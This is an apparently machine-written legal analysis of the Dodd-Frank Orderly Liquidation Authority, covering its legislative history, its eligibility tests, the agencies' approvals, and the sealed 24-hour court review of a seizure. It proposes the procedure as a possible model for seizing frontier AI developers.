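# The Dodd-Frank Orderly Liquidation Authority as a Template for Seizing Dangerous AI Developers

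## What the Orderly Liquidation Authority is and where its court step came from

The Orderly Liquidation Authority lets the United States government seize a failing financial company and wind up its affairs outside the bankruptcy courts. Congress created the procedure in Title II of the Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act, which President Obama signed on July 21, 2010, and lawyers often call it Title II. The company is put under a receiver, which takes over its property and management, pays its creditors and ends its affairs. The receiver is the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the agency that closes failed banks.

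First, the boards of two agencies, normally the Federal Reserve and the FDIC, must each recommend a seizure by a two-thirds vote. The Treasury Secretary, in consultation with the President, must then find, among other things, that the company is in default or in danger of default and that its failure would damage the country's financial stability. If the company's directors consent, the Secretary appoints the FDIC as receiver. If they refuse, the Secretary files a sealed petition with the federal district court in Washington. The court can reject the petition only if it finds the Secretary's decision "arbitrary and capricious", a deferential standard that tests whether the decision was reasoned and supported rather than whether it was right. If the court does not rule within 24 hours, the petition is granted automatically. The FDIC then runs the company, moves the parts worth keeping into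 a temporary "bridge" company, settles creditors' claims and liquidates the rest.

Title II requires a judge to rule in secret within a day, which is unusual in American law. Congress based Title II on two older procedures, neither of which has this step. The Senate added it late, and it causes most of Title II's constitutional problems.

### September 2008

On September 15, 2008, the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy. Within hours credit markets froze and the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 504 points. The next day the government began advancing money to the insurer American International Group (AIG) to prevent its collapse, and the total eventually reached $182 billion. Within weeks Congress had set up a $700 billion fund for other firms that officials thought too big to fail. According to *Dodd-Frank Orderly Liquidation Authority* (Merrill and Merrill, 2014), a study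 of Title II's constitutional problems, observers concluded from these events that bankruptcy could not cope with a firm like Lehman and that the only alternative under existing law was a bailout.

Lehman got into trouble because it funded long-term loans with short-term borrowing from other financial firms, secured by collateral such as mortgage-backed securities. When the housing bubble began to burst, nobody could be sure what the collateral was worth. Lehman's lenders asked for more of it, and once rumors of insolvency spread, they ran on the firm as depositors run on a bank, refusing to deal with it at all.

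A bankruptcy filing would normally halt such a run because it triggers an automatic stay, an order that bars creditors from collecting while the court decides who gets what. Miller (2009) explained in testimony to Congress that the stay gives a company time to reorganize or to liquidate in an orderly way. But Congress had exempted many of the short-term contracts on which Lehman relied, so the lenders who mattered most could still collect.

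The FDIC could have seized Lehman if it had been an ordinary commercial bank, but no statute gave anyone that power over an investment bank or an insurance group. The Treasury's White Paper of June 2009, which set out the Administration's reform plans, said that because of this gap officials could save AIG and the investment bank Bear Stearns only through the Federal Reserve's lending powers, which were not enough to save Lehman. Large groups with many kinds of subsidiary posed another problem. A senator's speech in the Congressional Record (2010) described how a failed bank holding company would be split up, with the bank going to the FDIC, the insurance affiliates to state liquidators and the securities affiliate to Chapter 7, the liquidation chapter of the Bankruptcy Code.

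Not everyone accepts this account of the crisis. Scott (2012), in *Dodd-Frank*, reported the belief that disaster followed because nobody could take Lehman over like a failed bank, but added "correct or not". The bankruptcy scholar David Skeel, testifying in October 2009, put his objections under the heading "The Lehman Myth". Wallison (2016), in *Title II of Dodd-Frank*, argues that a reversal of policy caused the panic. The government had rescued the much smaller Bear Stearns six months before Lehman fell. Managers of large firms concluded that they could expect a rescue too and saw little need to raise more capital, so the refusal to save Lehman caught the whole market unprepared. He adds that no other large firm failed because of its exposure to Lehman; AIG, Wachovia and Washington Mutual had bad mortgage assets of their own.

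Wallison offers good evidence that Lehman's losses did not cause its trading partners to fail one by one. His evidence against a run is weaker, because lenders who see one firm fail may pull their money out of every firm with similar assets, including firms that never dealt with Lehman. He and his opponents agree that the Act's sponsors wrote Title II because they believed the bankruptcy filing had caused the panic.

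Congress could have broken up the largest firms, forced them to hold more capital, or ended the exemption that let Lehman's lenders escape the bankruptcy stay. Merrill and Merrill think any of these would have made a fairly simple bill, and they attribute the failure to consider them to the financial industry's opposition. That left a special procedure for a large firm's failure, which would spare taxpayers and keep the firm out of the ordinary bankruptcy courts.

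### Two older ways to close a failed firm

Merrill attached a draft of the later article to *Constitutional Problems Associated with Dodd-Frank Title II*, his 2013 testimony to a House committee. The draft describes the two procedures that Congress had before it.

Officials carry out nearly every step of a bank receivership. The bank's supervisor sends the FDIC a "failing bank letter", or the FDIC identifies the problem itself. A planning team then examines the bank's books in confidence. The FDIC invites other banks to bid, under confidentiality agreements and through a secure website, and its board approves the solution that costs the insurance fund least, most often a sale to a healthy bank. The receiver is typically appointed on a Friday afternoon. Over the weekend officials secure the premises, take the books and change the locks and signs, and on Monday morning the branches open under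 their new owner. The process depends on secrecy, because depositors who learned of the plan in advance would quickly empty their accounts.

A court can review the seizure, and give the bank back, only after the government has taken it. Lawyers call this ex post review. The bank has a short time, typically 30 days, to ask a federal district court to dissolve the receivership. The statutes do not limit the issues the judge may consider or set a deadline for the ruling, and the judge is apparently meant to consider the facts and law afresh.

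Banks rarely use this right. By the time a judge could rule, the FDIC has usually transferred the deposits and assets to someone else, and those transfers would be hard to reverse. A lawsuit also publicizes the regulators' low opinion of the bank, so a bank that was solvent when seized would probably be insolvent by the time it won. Merrill and Merrill still think the right is worth having, because officials who know they may have to justify a seizure in open court are less likely to abuse the power. This is plausible, but the right is used so rarely that there is little evidence either way.

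In bankruptcy, by contrast, a court presides in public from the first day. Witnesses testify under oath, the judge writes opinions, creditors receive notice and a hearing before any decision that materially affects them, and almost every ruling can be appealed. Federal district courts hold the jurisdiction but routinely refer the cases to bankruptcy judges, who serve fourteen-year terms. Bankruptcy judges lack the life tenure and protected salary that Article III of the Constitution gives other federal judges, a difference that mattered a good deal in 2010.

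Title II takes its procedures from the bank model, with the FDIC in charge throughout, and much of its treatment of creditors from the Bankruptcy Code. Its first step, which comes from neither, is before-seizure review, or ex ante review, in which a court examines the government's case before the government takes the firm. In principle, this protects an owner better than a lawsuit afterwards. But an ordinary trial would take months and alert every lender in the market, so the judge must work very fast and in secret.

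### How a judge came into the procedure

The Obama Administration's draft bill, released on July 22, 2009, followed the bank model and had no such judge. The Treasury Secretary would appoint the receiver after two-thirds of the Federal Reserve Board and two-thirds of the FDIC's board had recommended it. People came to call this arrangement the "three keys". Since 1991, the FDIC had needed a similar set of approvals to depart from the cheapest way of closing a bank when financial stability was at stake. The seized company would then have 30 days to sue, with no limit on the issues the court could review or the time it could take. The House bill, H.R. 4173, kept this design largely intact.

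The Senate Banking Committee, chaired by Christopher Dodd, kept the three required approvals and added a fourth. Its spring 2010 bill required the Secretary to petition a new panel of three judges from the federal bankruptcy court in Delaware. The panel could consider only whether "substantial evidence" supported the Secretary's finding that the company was in default or in danger of default. Substantial evidence is a familiar and fairly lenient test in American administrative law, under which the official wins if a reasonable person could have reached the same finding on the record.

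In its report, the committee justified involving judges by calling for a "very high" threshold for using the new power. Cadwalader's *U.S. Senate Bill Creates New Regime for Orderly Liquidation of Financial Companies*, a law firm's summary, quotes the report's "strong presumption" that ordinary bankruptcy would continue to handle failed financial firms, including large and complex ones. The report did not explain why the judges should be bankruptcy judges. Merrill and Merrill suppose that the committee wanted people who could recognize an insolvent firm and had a reputation for independence.

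Involving judges created a problem because the three agencies are used to acting in secret and courts are not. The committee responded by fitting the court's procedure to the agencies' habits. The panel would sit in strict confidence, with criminal penalties for disclosure, and would have to decide within 24 hours of receiving the petition. The bill therefore already provided for a secret one-day hearing when bankruptcy judges were to conduct it, and those who later changed the court kept that procedure.

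Two sets of lawyers objected almost at once. The first was the Judicial Conference, the policy-making body of the federal courts. Its secretary, James Duff, wrote to the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee on April 12, 2010, warning that the panel's power might exceed what the Constitution allows judges without Article III protections. In 1982 the Supreme Court had struck down an earlier bankruptcy statute for giving such judges too much of the federal judicial power, as the Federal Judicial Center recounts. Duff also observed that reviewing a Treasury Secretary's decision is more like hearing an ordinary appeal from a government agency than a bankruptcy case, and so better suited to an Article III court. He added that the difficulties of having three judges assemble, hold a hearing and write an opinion within 24 hours "may be insurmountable".

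Jeff Sessions, the senior Republican on the Judiciary Committee, read much of this letter to the Senate in an April 22 floor speech, *Financial Regulatory Reform* (Sessions, 2010). He went further than Duff, arguing that large failed firms belonged in open bankruptcy court, where executives testify under oath and stockholders, creditors and workers can all have lawyers. The Conference had taken no position on removing these firms from bankruptcy.

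The Justice Department raised the second objection in *Constitutional Concerns Presented by Proposed Orderly Liquidation Authority Panel* (2010), an April 19 letter to the Treasury from the office that advises the executive branch on constitutional questions. The office's lawyers could not tell which branch of government the panel would belong to, and they saw problems either way. If it belonged to the executive branch, its judges might well count as principal officers, because no superior official could overrule the panel or remove its members. Only the President may appoint principal officers, with the Senate's consent, but under the bill a bankruptcy court's chief judge would pick the panel's members. If the panel belonged to the judicial branch, judges without life tenure would be issuing final decisions on their own authority, which deepened the concern about the separation of powers.

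The department's lawyers suggested two fixes. Congress could give the petitions to an Article III court, which could refer them to the panel and take them back when appropriate, or it could fill the panel with Article III judges. Under either fix, cases in which the company consented would probably have to be handled outside the Article III courts, because those courts may decide only real disputes, and a company that agrees to its own seizure has no dispute with the government.

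Dodd and Richard Shelby, the Banking Committee's senior Republican, introduced their amendment on May 5, sixteen days after that letter. It replaced the Delaware panel with the federal district court in Washington, whose judges have Article III protection. If a company's directors consented, the Secretary would appoint the FDIC without going to court. The amendment also replaced the "substantial evidence" test with "arbitrary and capricious", which lawyers generally treat as more deferential, and gave the court a second question to decide, whether the firm was a financial company. The committee's bill had ordered the panel to decide within 24 hours but had not provided for a panel that failed to do so. The amendment dropped that order and provided instead that a petition still undecided after 24 hours would succeed by operation of law, which left a judge who needed more time in a worse position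 than before.

| Version | Who appoints the receiver | When a court looks at the case | What the court may ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administration draft (July 2009) and House bill | The Treasury Secretary | After the seizure, if the firm sues within 30 days | Any issue, with no deadline |
| Senate committee's bill (spring 2010) | The Treasury Secretary, once three Delaware bankruptcy judges authorize it | Before the seizure, within 24 hours | Whether substantial evidence supports the finding of default or danger of default |
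| Dodd-Shelby amendment (May 2010), the basis of the enacted text | The Treasury Secretary, once the directors consent or the district court in Washington authorizes it | Before the seizure; the petition succeeds automatically after 24 hours | Whether that finding, or the finding that the firm is a financial company, is arbitrary and capricious |

Few people seem to have noticed the change of court. *Resolution Authority* (2010), a post on the bankruptcy blog Credit Slips from the day of the amendment, listed the change first among a few consequences. ForexLive's news report on the vote, *Senate Approves Dodd-Shelby Amendment To End 'Too Big To Fail'*, led with the removal of a $50 billion fund that would have covered the cost of a major collapse.

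When negotiators from the two chambers met in June to reconcile their bills, the House side asked on June 17 to remove court review before a seizure, and the Senate side refused. The House asked again on June 23, the Senate refused again the next day, and the House gave way. Outside Congress, the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation had backed the House text because it also thought regulators should not have to wait for a court's approval in an emergency.

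Merrill and Merrill found nothing in the public record explaining why the Senate wanted an Article III judge. They infer that at least one senator made a judge's involvement a condition of his or her vote. Dodd needed sixty votes to overcome a filibuster, so he had to rely on several wavering Democrats and at least two Republicans, including the newly elected Scott Brown of Massachusetts.

The April letters suggest a different explanation for part of the story. The amendment did very nearly what the Justice Department's lawyers had advised, including providing a separate route for companies that consent. The new standard of review also fits the letters. Duff had said the proceeding resembled a court's review of an agency decision, and "arbitrary and capricious" is the usual test in such reviews. No document shows that Dodd or Shelby acted on either letter, so this connection is also an inference,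 though the details match closely. But the letters cannot explain why the Senate refused to yield in June. The House text had no bankruptcy panel and therefore none of the panel's defects, so a Senate that cared only about curing those defects could have accepted it. The need for sixty votes remains the better guess for why it refused.

Merrill and Merrill call the Senate's version "an unforced legislative error" and think Congress should restore the House text. That is a little hard on the drafters of May 2010. Once the Senate had insisted on a court's approval in advance, moving the decision from bankruptcy judges to a judge with life tenure answered a serious objection. But the change also put an Article III judge in a secret proceeding that the committee had designed for bankruptcy judges, and the constitutional arguments against Title II have centered on that combination ever since.

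Title II applies only to financial companies. It is relevant to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because they too might one day pose a danger that grows with every hour of delay or warning. For instance, a developer that learned of a coming seizure could send copies of its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, out of the government's reach. Any statute for seizing such a company would have to settle the question the House and Senate fought over in 2010, whether a judge should review the government's case before or after the seizure.

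## Which firms can be seized and who must agree

### What counts as a financial company

Title II reaches only a "financial company", which the U.S. Code's *Definitions* for Title II, at 12 U.S.C. 5381, define narrowly. The company must be organized under federal or state law, so a foreign parent falls outside even if its American subsidiaries do not. It must also fit one of four descriptions:

- a bank holding company, which is a company that controls a bank;
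- a nonbank financial company that the Federal Reserve supervises;
- a company "predominantly engaged" in activities that the Federal Reserve classes as financial or incidental to finance;
- a subsidiary of any of these that is itself predominantly engaged in such activities.

Congress left out insured banks, which the FDIC could already close. It also left out government bodies, the lenders of the Farm Credit System, and the federally chartered housing finance companies, such as Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

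A company is not "predominantly" engaged in financial activities if less than 85 percent of its whole corporate group's consolidated revenue comes from them. Revenue from owning or controlling a bank counts toward the 85 percent. Congress told the FDIC to set the details by regulation, in consultation with the Treasury Secretary.

Suppose a group takes in $20 billion a year, of which $16.5 billion comes from lending and securities trading and $3.5 billion from selling software. Its financial share is 82.5 percent, so the parent company falls below the 85 percent threshold. If the group then sells a software division that brings in $1 billion, the share rises to 16.5/19, or about 86.8 percent, and the parent meets the threshold. The sale changes the result without changing the group's loan book or the damage its failure could do to its lenders, because the test depends only on where a company's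 revenue comes from.

The floor on financial revenue does not apply to bank holding companies or to nonbank companies under Federal Reserve supervision, so Title II covers those companies whatever else they sell. If the software group keeps its lending business in a separate corporation, almost all of that corporation's revenue is financial. On a natural reading of the text, the government could then seize the lending corporation but not its parent. A frontier AI developer that earns its revenue from subscriptions and licences fits none of the four descriptions.

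### In default or in danger of default

A financial company must also be failing. The U.S. Code's *Systemic risk determination* section, 12 U.S.C. 5383, sets out four tests of being "in default or in danger of default", and a company that meets any one of them qualifies:

- A bankruptcy case has begun, or probably will begin promptly.
- The company has incurred, or probably will incur, losses that will use up all or substantially all of its capital, and it has no reasonable prospect of avoiding this.
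- Its assets are worth less than its obligations, or probably will be.
- It cannot pay its obligations in the normal course of business, or probably will not be able to. Debts that it disputes in good faith do not count.

A company can meet some of the tests but not others. Take a firm with $500 billion of assets and $475 billion of debts, which leaves $25 billion of capital. If it expects to lose $24 billion on mortgages, it meets the capital test even though its assets still exceed its debts. If it expects to lose $30 billion, it meets the asset test as well. If it expects no losses, but $100 billion of its debt falls due this week, its lenders refuse to renew, and it can raise only $30 billion, it meets the last test while remaining solvent on paper, so a run by short-term lenders, like the one that struck Lehman, can be enough on its own.

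Each test includes a forecast, but only the bankruptcy test specifies how soon the expected event must happen. The asset test also depends on valuations, which are least reliable in a panic. A Treasury Secretary facing doubts like those over Lehman's collateral could defend a decision either way.

Under the bankruptcy test, a company that would rather go through the ordinary courts gives the Secretary the first finding needed to seize it when it files for bankruptcy or visibly prepares to. The Secretary must also find that bankruptcy would do serious harm.

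### The Secretary's seven findings

Default is the first of seven findings the Secretary must make. Some are facts that a document could prove, while others are forecasts or choices about who should bear a loss.

| What the Secretary must find | Kind of finding |
|---|---|
| 1. The company is in default or in danger of default | Fact if the default has happened, otherwise a prediction |
| 2. Its failure, and its resolution under other federal or state law, would seriously harm the country's financial stability | Prediction |
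| 3. No viable private alternative is available to prevent the default | Part fact, part judgment of what is viable |
| 4. The effect on creditors, trading partners and shareholders is appropriate, given the effect on financial stability | Policy judgment |
| 5. Using Title II would avoid or reduce the harm, considering the cost to the Treasury and the risk of encouraging reckless lending and investment | Prediction and policy judgment |
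| 6. A federal regulator has ordered the company to convert all of its convertible debt that is subject to the order | Fact |
| 7. The company is a financial company | Fact, once the legal definition is clear |

The second finding is the main justification for using Title II. It requires the Secretary to compare how a firm's collapse would unfold in bankruptcy with how it would unfold if the FDIC handled it. Through this requirement, the statute keeps the Senate committee's "strong presumption" in favor of bankruptcy. But a court may review only the first and seventh findings, so no judge reviews the Secretary's comparison.

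The sixth finding concerns debt that turns into shares when a regulator orders it, which makes the lenders absorb losses as owners. The text does not cover companies without such debt. Presumably the condition does not apply to them, since otherwise many failing firms would fall outside Title II for no evident reason.

Under the statute, the Secretary "shall" proceed if he or she makes all seven findings on a proper recommendation. But a Secretary who does not want to seize a company can avoid this duty by declining to make one of the findings, such as that the effect on the company's creditors would be appropriate.

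The Secretary must document the determination and send congressional leaders and the two banking committees a summary of its basis within 24 hours of appointing the receiver. The FDIC must report to the committees within 60 days, and the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, must review the basis for the decision. These duties may make a Secretary more careful, but they all come after the receiver has taken over the company.

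### The three keys

The Secretary cannot act on these findings without a written recommendation from the Federal Reserve and FDIC boards, which Title II requires two-thirds of the members then serving on each board to approve. The recommendation must evaluate, among other things, whether the company is in default, why bankruptcy is unsuitable, whether a private rescue is likely, and how creditors would fare. Either board can take up the question itself, or the Secretary can ask them to.

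The third step is a decision by the Treasury Secretary, who must consult the President but does not need the President's consent. In practice, the Secretary is unlikely to seize a major company against the President's wishes, because the President can dismiss the Secretary.

If the company or its largest American subsidiary by assets is a securities broker or dealer, the recommendation needs a two-thirds vote of the members of the Securities and Exchange Commission instead of the FDIC's directors. If either is an insurer, the Director of the Federal Insurance Office must approve instead. In both cases, the agencies making the recommendation must still consult the FDIC.

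For insurers, the substitute approval from the Federal Insurance Office is a weak check, because the office is part of the Treasury and the Secretary appoints its director. State law still governs the liquidation of the insurance company itself. The FDIC can start that case in state court only if the state regulator has failed to do so within 60 days of the Secretary's determination.

The number of people who must agree depends on how many seats are filled. *Fed-Gouverneurin Lisa Cook*, an article on a German investor site, reports that the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee voted 10 to 2 on October 28, 2026. That committee has twelve votes when complete, including one for each of the Federal Reserve Board's seven governors, so the count implies a full board. Two-thirds of seven is 4.67, so five governors must vote for a seizure.

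The FDIC's board has five seats, but American Banker's *Travis Hill confirmed as FDIC chair* counted only three members: Hill, Comptroller of the Currency Jonathan Gould, and Russell Vought, the acting director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. A mid-2026 FDIC directory still showed the other two seats vacant. If they remain vacant, a seizure needs the agreement of eight people: five governors, two FDIC directors and the Secretary.

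The vacancies remove a check that the two-thirds rule would provide. Banking Dive reported in 2025 that no more than three of the five directors may belong to the same party. Two-thirds of a full board means four votes, so at least one would have to come from outside the largest party. With only three directors, all from the President's side, two can give the FDIC's approval.

The empty seats are reserved for the other party. The Trump administration had announced no plan to nominate Democrats to them, according to American Banker's *Senate Dems press White House to fill vacancies on FDIC, NCUA*. Under President Biden, the board also had two empty seats for about nine months before he nominated two Republicans.

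### Whether the keys are independent

Requiring three approvals protects a company only if the people who give them are free to refuse. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court reached opposite results in two cases that bear on this.

In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court held 6 to 3 that Congress may not stop the President from firing members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The President can now likely fire the members of dozens of similar agencies too, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). That analysis does not mention the FDIC. But the Court reasoned that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a congressional mandate against private parties, and the FDIC does this whenever it closes a bank. So the President can probably fire the FDIC's directors at will too.

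Even before the ruling, the President was close to controlling the FDIC's decision. The Comptroller heads a bureau of the Treasury, and Vought has also served as the White House budget director. On a board of three, those two could outvote the chairman and give the FDIC's consent to a seizure.

The Federal Reserve's consent is different because a President may remove its governors only for cause. A five-justice majority of the Supreme Court upheld that rule in *Trump v. Cook* (2026). President Trump had tried to fire Governor Lisa Cook in August 2025, citing alleged mortgage fraud, which she denies. The Court refused to let the firing take effect while the litigation continued, and held that Cook had a right to notice and some opportunity to respond. It also called for a "substantial threshold" for cause, because a governor who knew that any misstep could serve as a pretext for firing her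 would vote with that in mind.

This protection rests on a tradition of keeping monetary policy out of politics, but a vote to seize a private company is not monetary policy. Jones Day (2026) notes that both concurring and dissenting Justices saw open questions about how much executive power the Federal Reserve may exercise while its governors have this protection. A future litigant could argue that Title II gives the Federal Reserve too much of that power.

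The *Cook* opinion itself offers a decent answer. It describes containing the damage from a major institution's failure as one of the reasons the country needed an independent central bank, which is close to the stated purpose of Title II. As long as the for-cause rule stands, it protects a governor however she votes, so a President could not lawfully fire her just for opposing a seizure.

Trump could still try to remove Cook for something else. The Court left room for a second attempt with proper notice, and the White House set up a committee to consider the charges. Ballard Spahr's *Trump Committee To Hold Hearing On Possible Removal Of Lisa D. Cook* (2026) gives December 14 as the date of the committee's closed hearing. Cook's lawyers have said she will not take part because they consider the outcome predetermined, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal Reserve’s Cook refuses to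 participate in White House hearing* (2026).

The President could make a seizure easier to approve by removing a governor who opposes it, because Title II requires the votes of two-thirds of the members "then serving". On a full board of seven, approval takes five votes, so three governors can block a seizure. If the President removed one of the three, the other four governors would be enough to approve it on a board of six, and the Senate would not need to confirm a replacement.

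Chief Justice Roberts's opinion in *Slaughter* defends presidential control on the ground that officials whom the President can remove remain accountable to him, and he to the people (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court*, 2026). Voters may well want one person to blame for a decision as drastic as taking over a large company. But they can assign blame only after the seizure. If a President wanted to seize a company for a bad reason, he could direct the Treasury and probably the FDIC, and only the Federal Reserve's governors could refuse without risking dismissal at will.

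### When the directors consent

After making the findings, the Secretary must notify the company. If its board of directors "acquiesces or consents", the case does not go before a judge. The company also loses its right to appeal, because U.S. Code section 5382 lets the appeals court hear a company's challenge only if the board did not acquiesce or consent.

Shareholders get no vote on whether the company agrees to be seized. The directors could hardly ask for their views, since recklessly revealing the Secretary's determination is a crime. Title II does not define "acquiesce" or give the board a minimum time to decide. A Secretary might treat a board's silence as acquiescence, and the company would then have to argue that it had never agreed.

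Under Section 207 of the Dodd-Frank Act, directors who acquiesce or consent in good faith to the FDIC's appointment as receiver are not liable to the company's shareholders or creditors for doing so. Without this protection, directors might fight a hopeless case to avoid being sued for giving the company away.

Section 207 protects directors who consent to a seizure but gives no comparable protection to those who resist. It covers only the decision to consent, not the directors' earlier conduct that brought the company to that point. Title II directs the FDIC to replace the managers responsible for the company's condition and to pursue those at fault, including for damages and the return of pay. Directors deciding whether to contest the seizure in court may therefore be worried about their own liability, and the statute makes consenting safer for them.

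## The sealed petition, the 24-hour hearing and the limits on review

If a company's directors refuse the takeover, the Secretary must ask the federal district court in Washington for permission to appoint the receiver. Title 12, Section 5382(a) of the U.S. Code governs the case from notice through appeal.

### From the notice to the hearing

The company has no right to take part in the process until the Secretary notifies it of the determination. The Treasury could create such a right by regulation, but it had not when Merrill testified in July 2013, and he thought it unlikely to do so. Directors of a failing firm will usually know that regulators are worried, but they may learn only from this notice that the Secretary has decided to act.

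The order of the statutory text suggests that notice must come before the petition, though Merrill does not think the statute requires this. The Secretary petitions only if the directors do not acquiesce or consent, and they can hardly refuse before someone has asked them. But Merrill's practical worry still applies, because Title II sets no minimum interval between notice and petition, so a Secretary could telephone the chairman at 5:00, hear a refusal at 5:20 and file at 5:30.

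The Secretary files the petition under seal and must give the court "all relevant findings" and the two agencies' recommendation. Title II does not expressly entitle the company to the data and financial models behind those findings. The company's lawyers would have to ask the judge for them after the 24 hours had begun.

The court must then notify the company and hold a confidential hearing at which the company may oppose the petition. Nobody else receives notice, so the company's shareholders, creditors, trading partners and most of its employees will not know that the case exists. Congress did not specify the form of the hearing, so a judge could take live testimony or only hear the lawyers argue.

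If the Secretary's determination passes the test, the judge must immediately authorize the Secretary to appoint the FDIC as receiver. Under the statute, the Secretary makes the appointment, although Merrill describes the court as making it.

### Twenty-four hours

The court has 24 hours from receiving the petition to rule, and the lawyers' requests for documents, their written arguments and the hearing must all take place in that time. If the judge has not ruled by the deadline, the petition is granted "by operation of law", the Secretary must appoint the FDIC as receiver, and the liquidation begins without further notice.

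The party that wants a court order usually bears the risk that the judge remains unpersuaded, but under Title II the company bears that risk if the judge has not ruled within 24 hours. A judge who doubts the government's figures but cannot yet explain what is wrong with them would normally ask for another brief or witness. Under Title II, waiting for one past the deadline has the same effect as ruling for the Secretary.

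The company can still appeal after an automatic grant, because the appeal deadline runs from the date the decision is "rendered or deemed rendered". But it would have no judge's reasoning to attack, so its lawyers would have to argue directly against the Secretary's findings.

### Refiling and appeals

A judge who finds the Secretary's determination arbitrary and capricious must immediately give the Secretary a written statement of each reason for that finding. The Secretary may then amend the petition and refile it at once. Title II doesn't limit the number of attempts, and Merrill concludes that the Secretary can evidently keep refiling until the court grants the petition. Congress told the court to write its procedural rules so that the opportunity to amend and refile would be "ongoing".

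Before refiling, Treasury staff could use the judge's reasons to supply a missing explanation or replace an outdated figure in an evening. But redrafting would not overcome a ruling that the company falls outside the legal definition of a financial company.

It is less clear what happens if the judge rejects figures the two agency boards relied on when they voted. The Treasury would point out that the statute lets the Secretary amend the petition and does not mention a new recommendation. The company could reply that the boards never recommended a seizure on the new grounds.

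The refiling rule also gives a hesitant judge one way to gain time. Courts often set aside an official's decision because the official has not explained it adequately. A judge who did so just before the deadline would dispose of the first petition, and a second would presumably start a new 24 hours. The judge could do this only if the explanation were inadequate, and may not want to after being told that markets may collapse by Monday.

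If the government wins, the receiver takes over immediately, and no court may suspend the decision while the company appeals. The company has 30 days to appeal to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court for Washington, and then 30 days from that court's decision to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case, which it may decline to do. Both courts must expedite the case but have no fixed deadline, and they may consider only the question that the district court considered.

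Only the Secretary and the company, acting through its board of directors, may appeal. Congress had to write an exception to let the board do so, because the FDIC acquires all the powers of the company and its directors when it becomes receiver (12 U.S.C. § 5390). Without the exception, the FDIC would control the company's appeal against the FDIC's own appointment.

The exception preserves the directors' right to appeal but does not give them money for lawyers, and by then the FDIC controls the company's accounts. Title II also requires the FDIC to remove the board. The statute does not settle whether dismissed directors can still appeal, but presumably they can, since otherwise the FDIC could end any challenge by dismissing them quickly.

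### The disclosure ban

Anyone who "recklessly discloses" the Secretary's determination, the petition or the fact that the case is pending faces a fine of up to $250,000, up to five years in prison, or both. The ban applies to any "person", which covers a director or a Treasury official and, on its face, a journalist. Recklessness generally means ignoring a known, serious risk, so prosecutors need not prove that someone meant to start a panic.

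The list omits the recommendation that the Federal Reserve and FDIC boards send to the Secretary. This provision therefore seems not to cover a board member who leaks a vote before the Secretary makes a determination, though other rules on official secrecy could still apply.

Congress wrote no exception for lawyers, accountants or possible rescuers. The company's right to oppose the petition must imply that its directors may talk to their lawyers, and probably to the experts those lawyers need. Talking to lenders is much riskier. A company that wants to prove its lenders will renew their loans can ask them for a promise, but it cannot safely explain why it needs one by the next afternoon, and an unexplained request could frighten them into leaving.

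The ban also has no end date. This hardly matters after a seizure, because the FDIC must promptly publish a notice inviting creditors to submit their claims. But if the judge rejects the petition and the Secretary gives up, no provision makes the case public, and the ban's wording still covers the Secretary's determination. Executives who told shareholders they had won would be taking a legal risk.

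### Local Civil Rule 85

Congress gave the district court six months from July 21, 2010, to write rules ensuring that it would decide petitions within 24 hours. Local Civil Rule 85 dates from January 19, 2011, two days before the six months ended. The original version required 48 hours' advance notice of any petition.

Merrill, citing a 2012 study by Congress's audit office, GAO's *Bankruptcy*, reports that the Treasury objected to the notice requirement. The court amended the rule on July 6, 2011. Merrill attributes the 48-hour requirement only to the rule "originally issued", which implies that the amendment removed or at least loosened it.

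Two days' warning would have let the court choose a judge, clear the calendar and read an unfamiliar statute before the 24 hours began. The Treasury disliked the idea, probably because officials had less than a weekend to react to some of the events of September 2008, and because each extra person who learns of a planned seizure may leak it. But if notice went only to the court, under seal, the added risk of a leak would have been small compared with the help to the judge.

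The court can change the rule again if it sends the new text to four congressional committees, so a company's lawyers would need to check the version in force on the day of the petition.

### What the judge may ask

The judge may decide whether the Secretary acted arbitrarily and capriciously in finding that the company is a financial company and that it is in default or in danger of default. The judge cannot review the Secretary's other five findings, even if the company has strong evidence against them.

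The company's lawyers would try to connect such evidence to a finding that the judge can review. Suppose an investor has offered $15 billion. The judge cannot review the Secretary's finding that no viable private rescue exists. But under the capital test, a company is in danger of default only if it has no reasonable prospect of avoiding the loss of its capital. The lawyers could argue that the offer gives the company such a prospect, and that the Secretary acted arbitrarily by ignoring it.

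The Supreme Court described the arbitrary-and-capricious standard in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). A decision fails if the official relied on factors Congress did not intend the official to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence. It also fails if it is so implausible that neither a difference of opinion nor the official's expertise could explain it.

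Courts normally apply this standard to the record the official had when making the decision. In a typical case about a regulation, companies have had months to add their objections and evidence to that record. Under Title II, the government assembles the record alone. If the judge follows the usual practice, the company can argue only from the government's file and cannot rely on its own appraisal of its assets. The right to "oppose the petition" suggests that Congress meant to allow the company more than that, but the statute does not mention new evidence.

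Merrill argues that the company could also raise constitutional objections at the hearing, because courts require very clear language before concluding that Congress has excluded such claims. He doubts that any judge could consider these objections properly in 24 hours.

### Legal errors after *Loper Bright*

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA), the general statute on court review of federal agencies, requires courts to set aside a decision that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law". Title II has only "arbitrary and capricious". The absence of "not in accordance with law" could matter when the two sides disagree over what "financial company" means.

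The omission would have mattered less before 2024. Under the 1984 *Chevron* doctrine, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute that it administered. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* and held that the APA requires judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. The Court relied largely on another part of the APA, under which courts must "decide all relevant questions of law".

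The Treasury could argue that Title II is different because Congress borrowed a familiar phrase but left out the part about legal error. On this view, a judge should ask only whether the Secretary's reading of the definition was reasonable, so something close to *Chevron* survives there. The 24-hour limit slightly supports this argument because it suggests that Congress wanted a quick check.

A company has at least three answers:

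- The Secretary must find that the company "satisfies the definition" in the statute. A Secretary who applies a mistaken definition has not made that finding.
- Courts have long treated a legal mistake as an abuse of discretion even when nobody mentions it separately, as the Supreme Court did in *Koon v. United States* (1996), a case about criminal sentencing.
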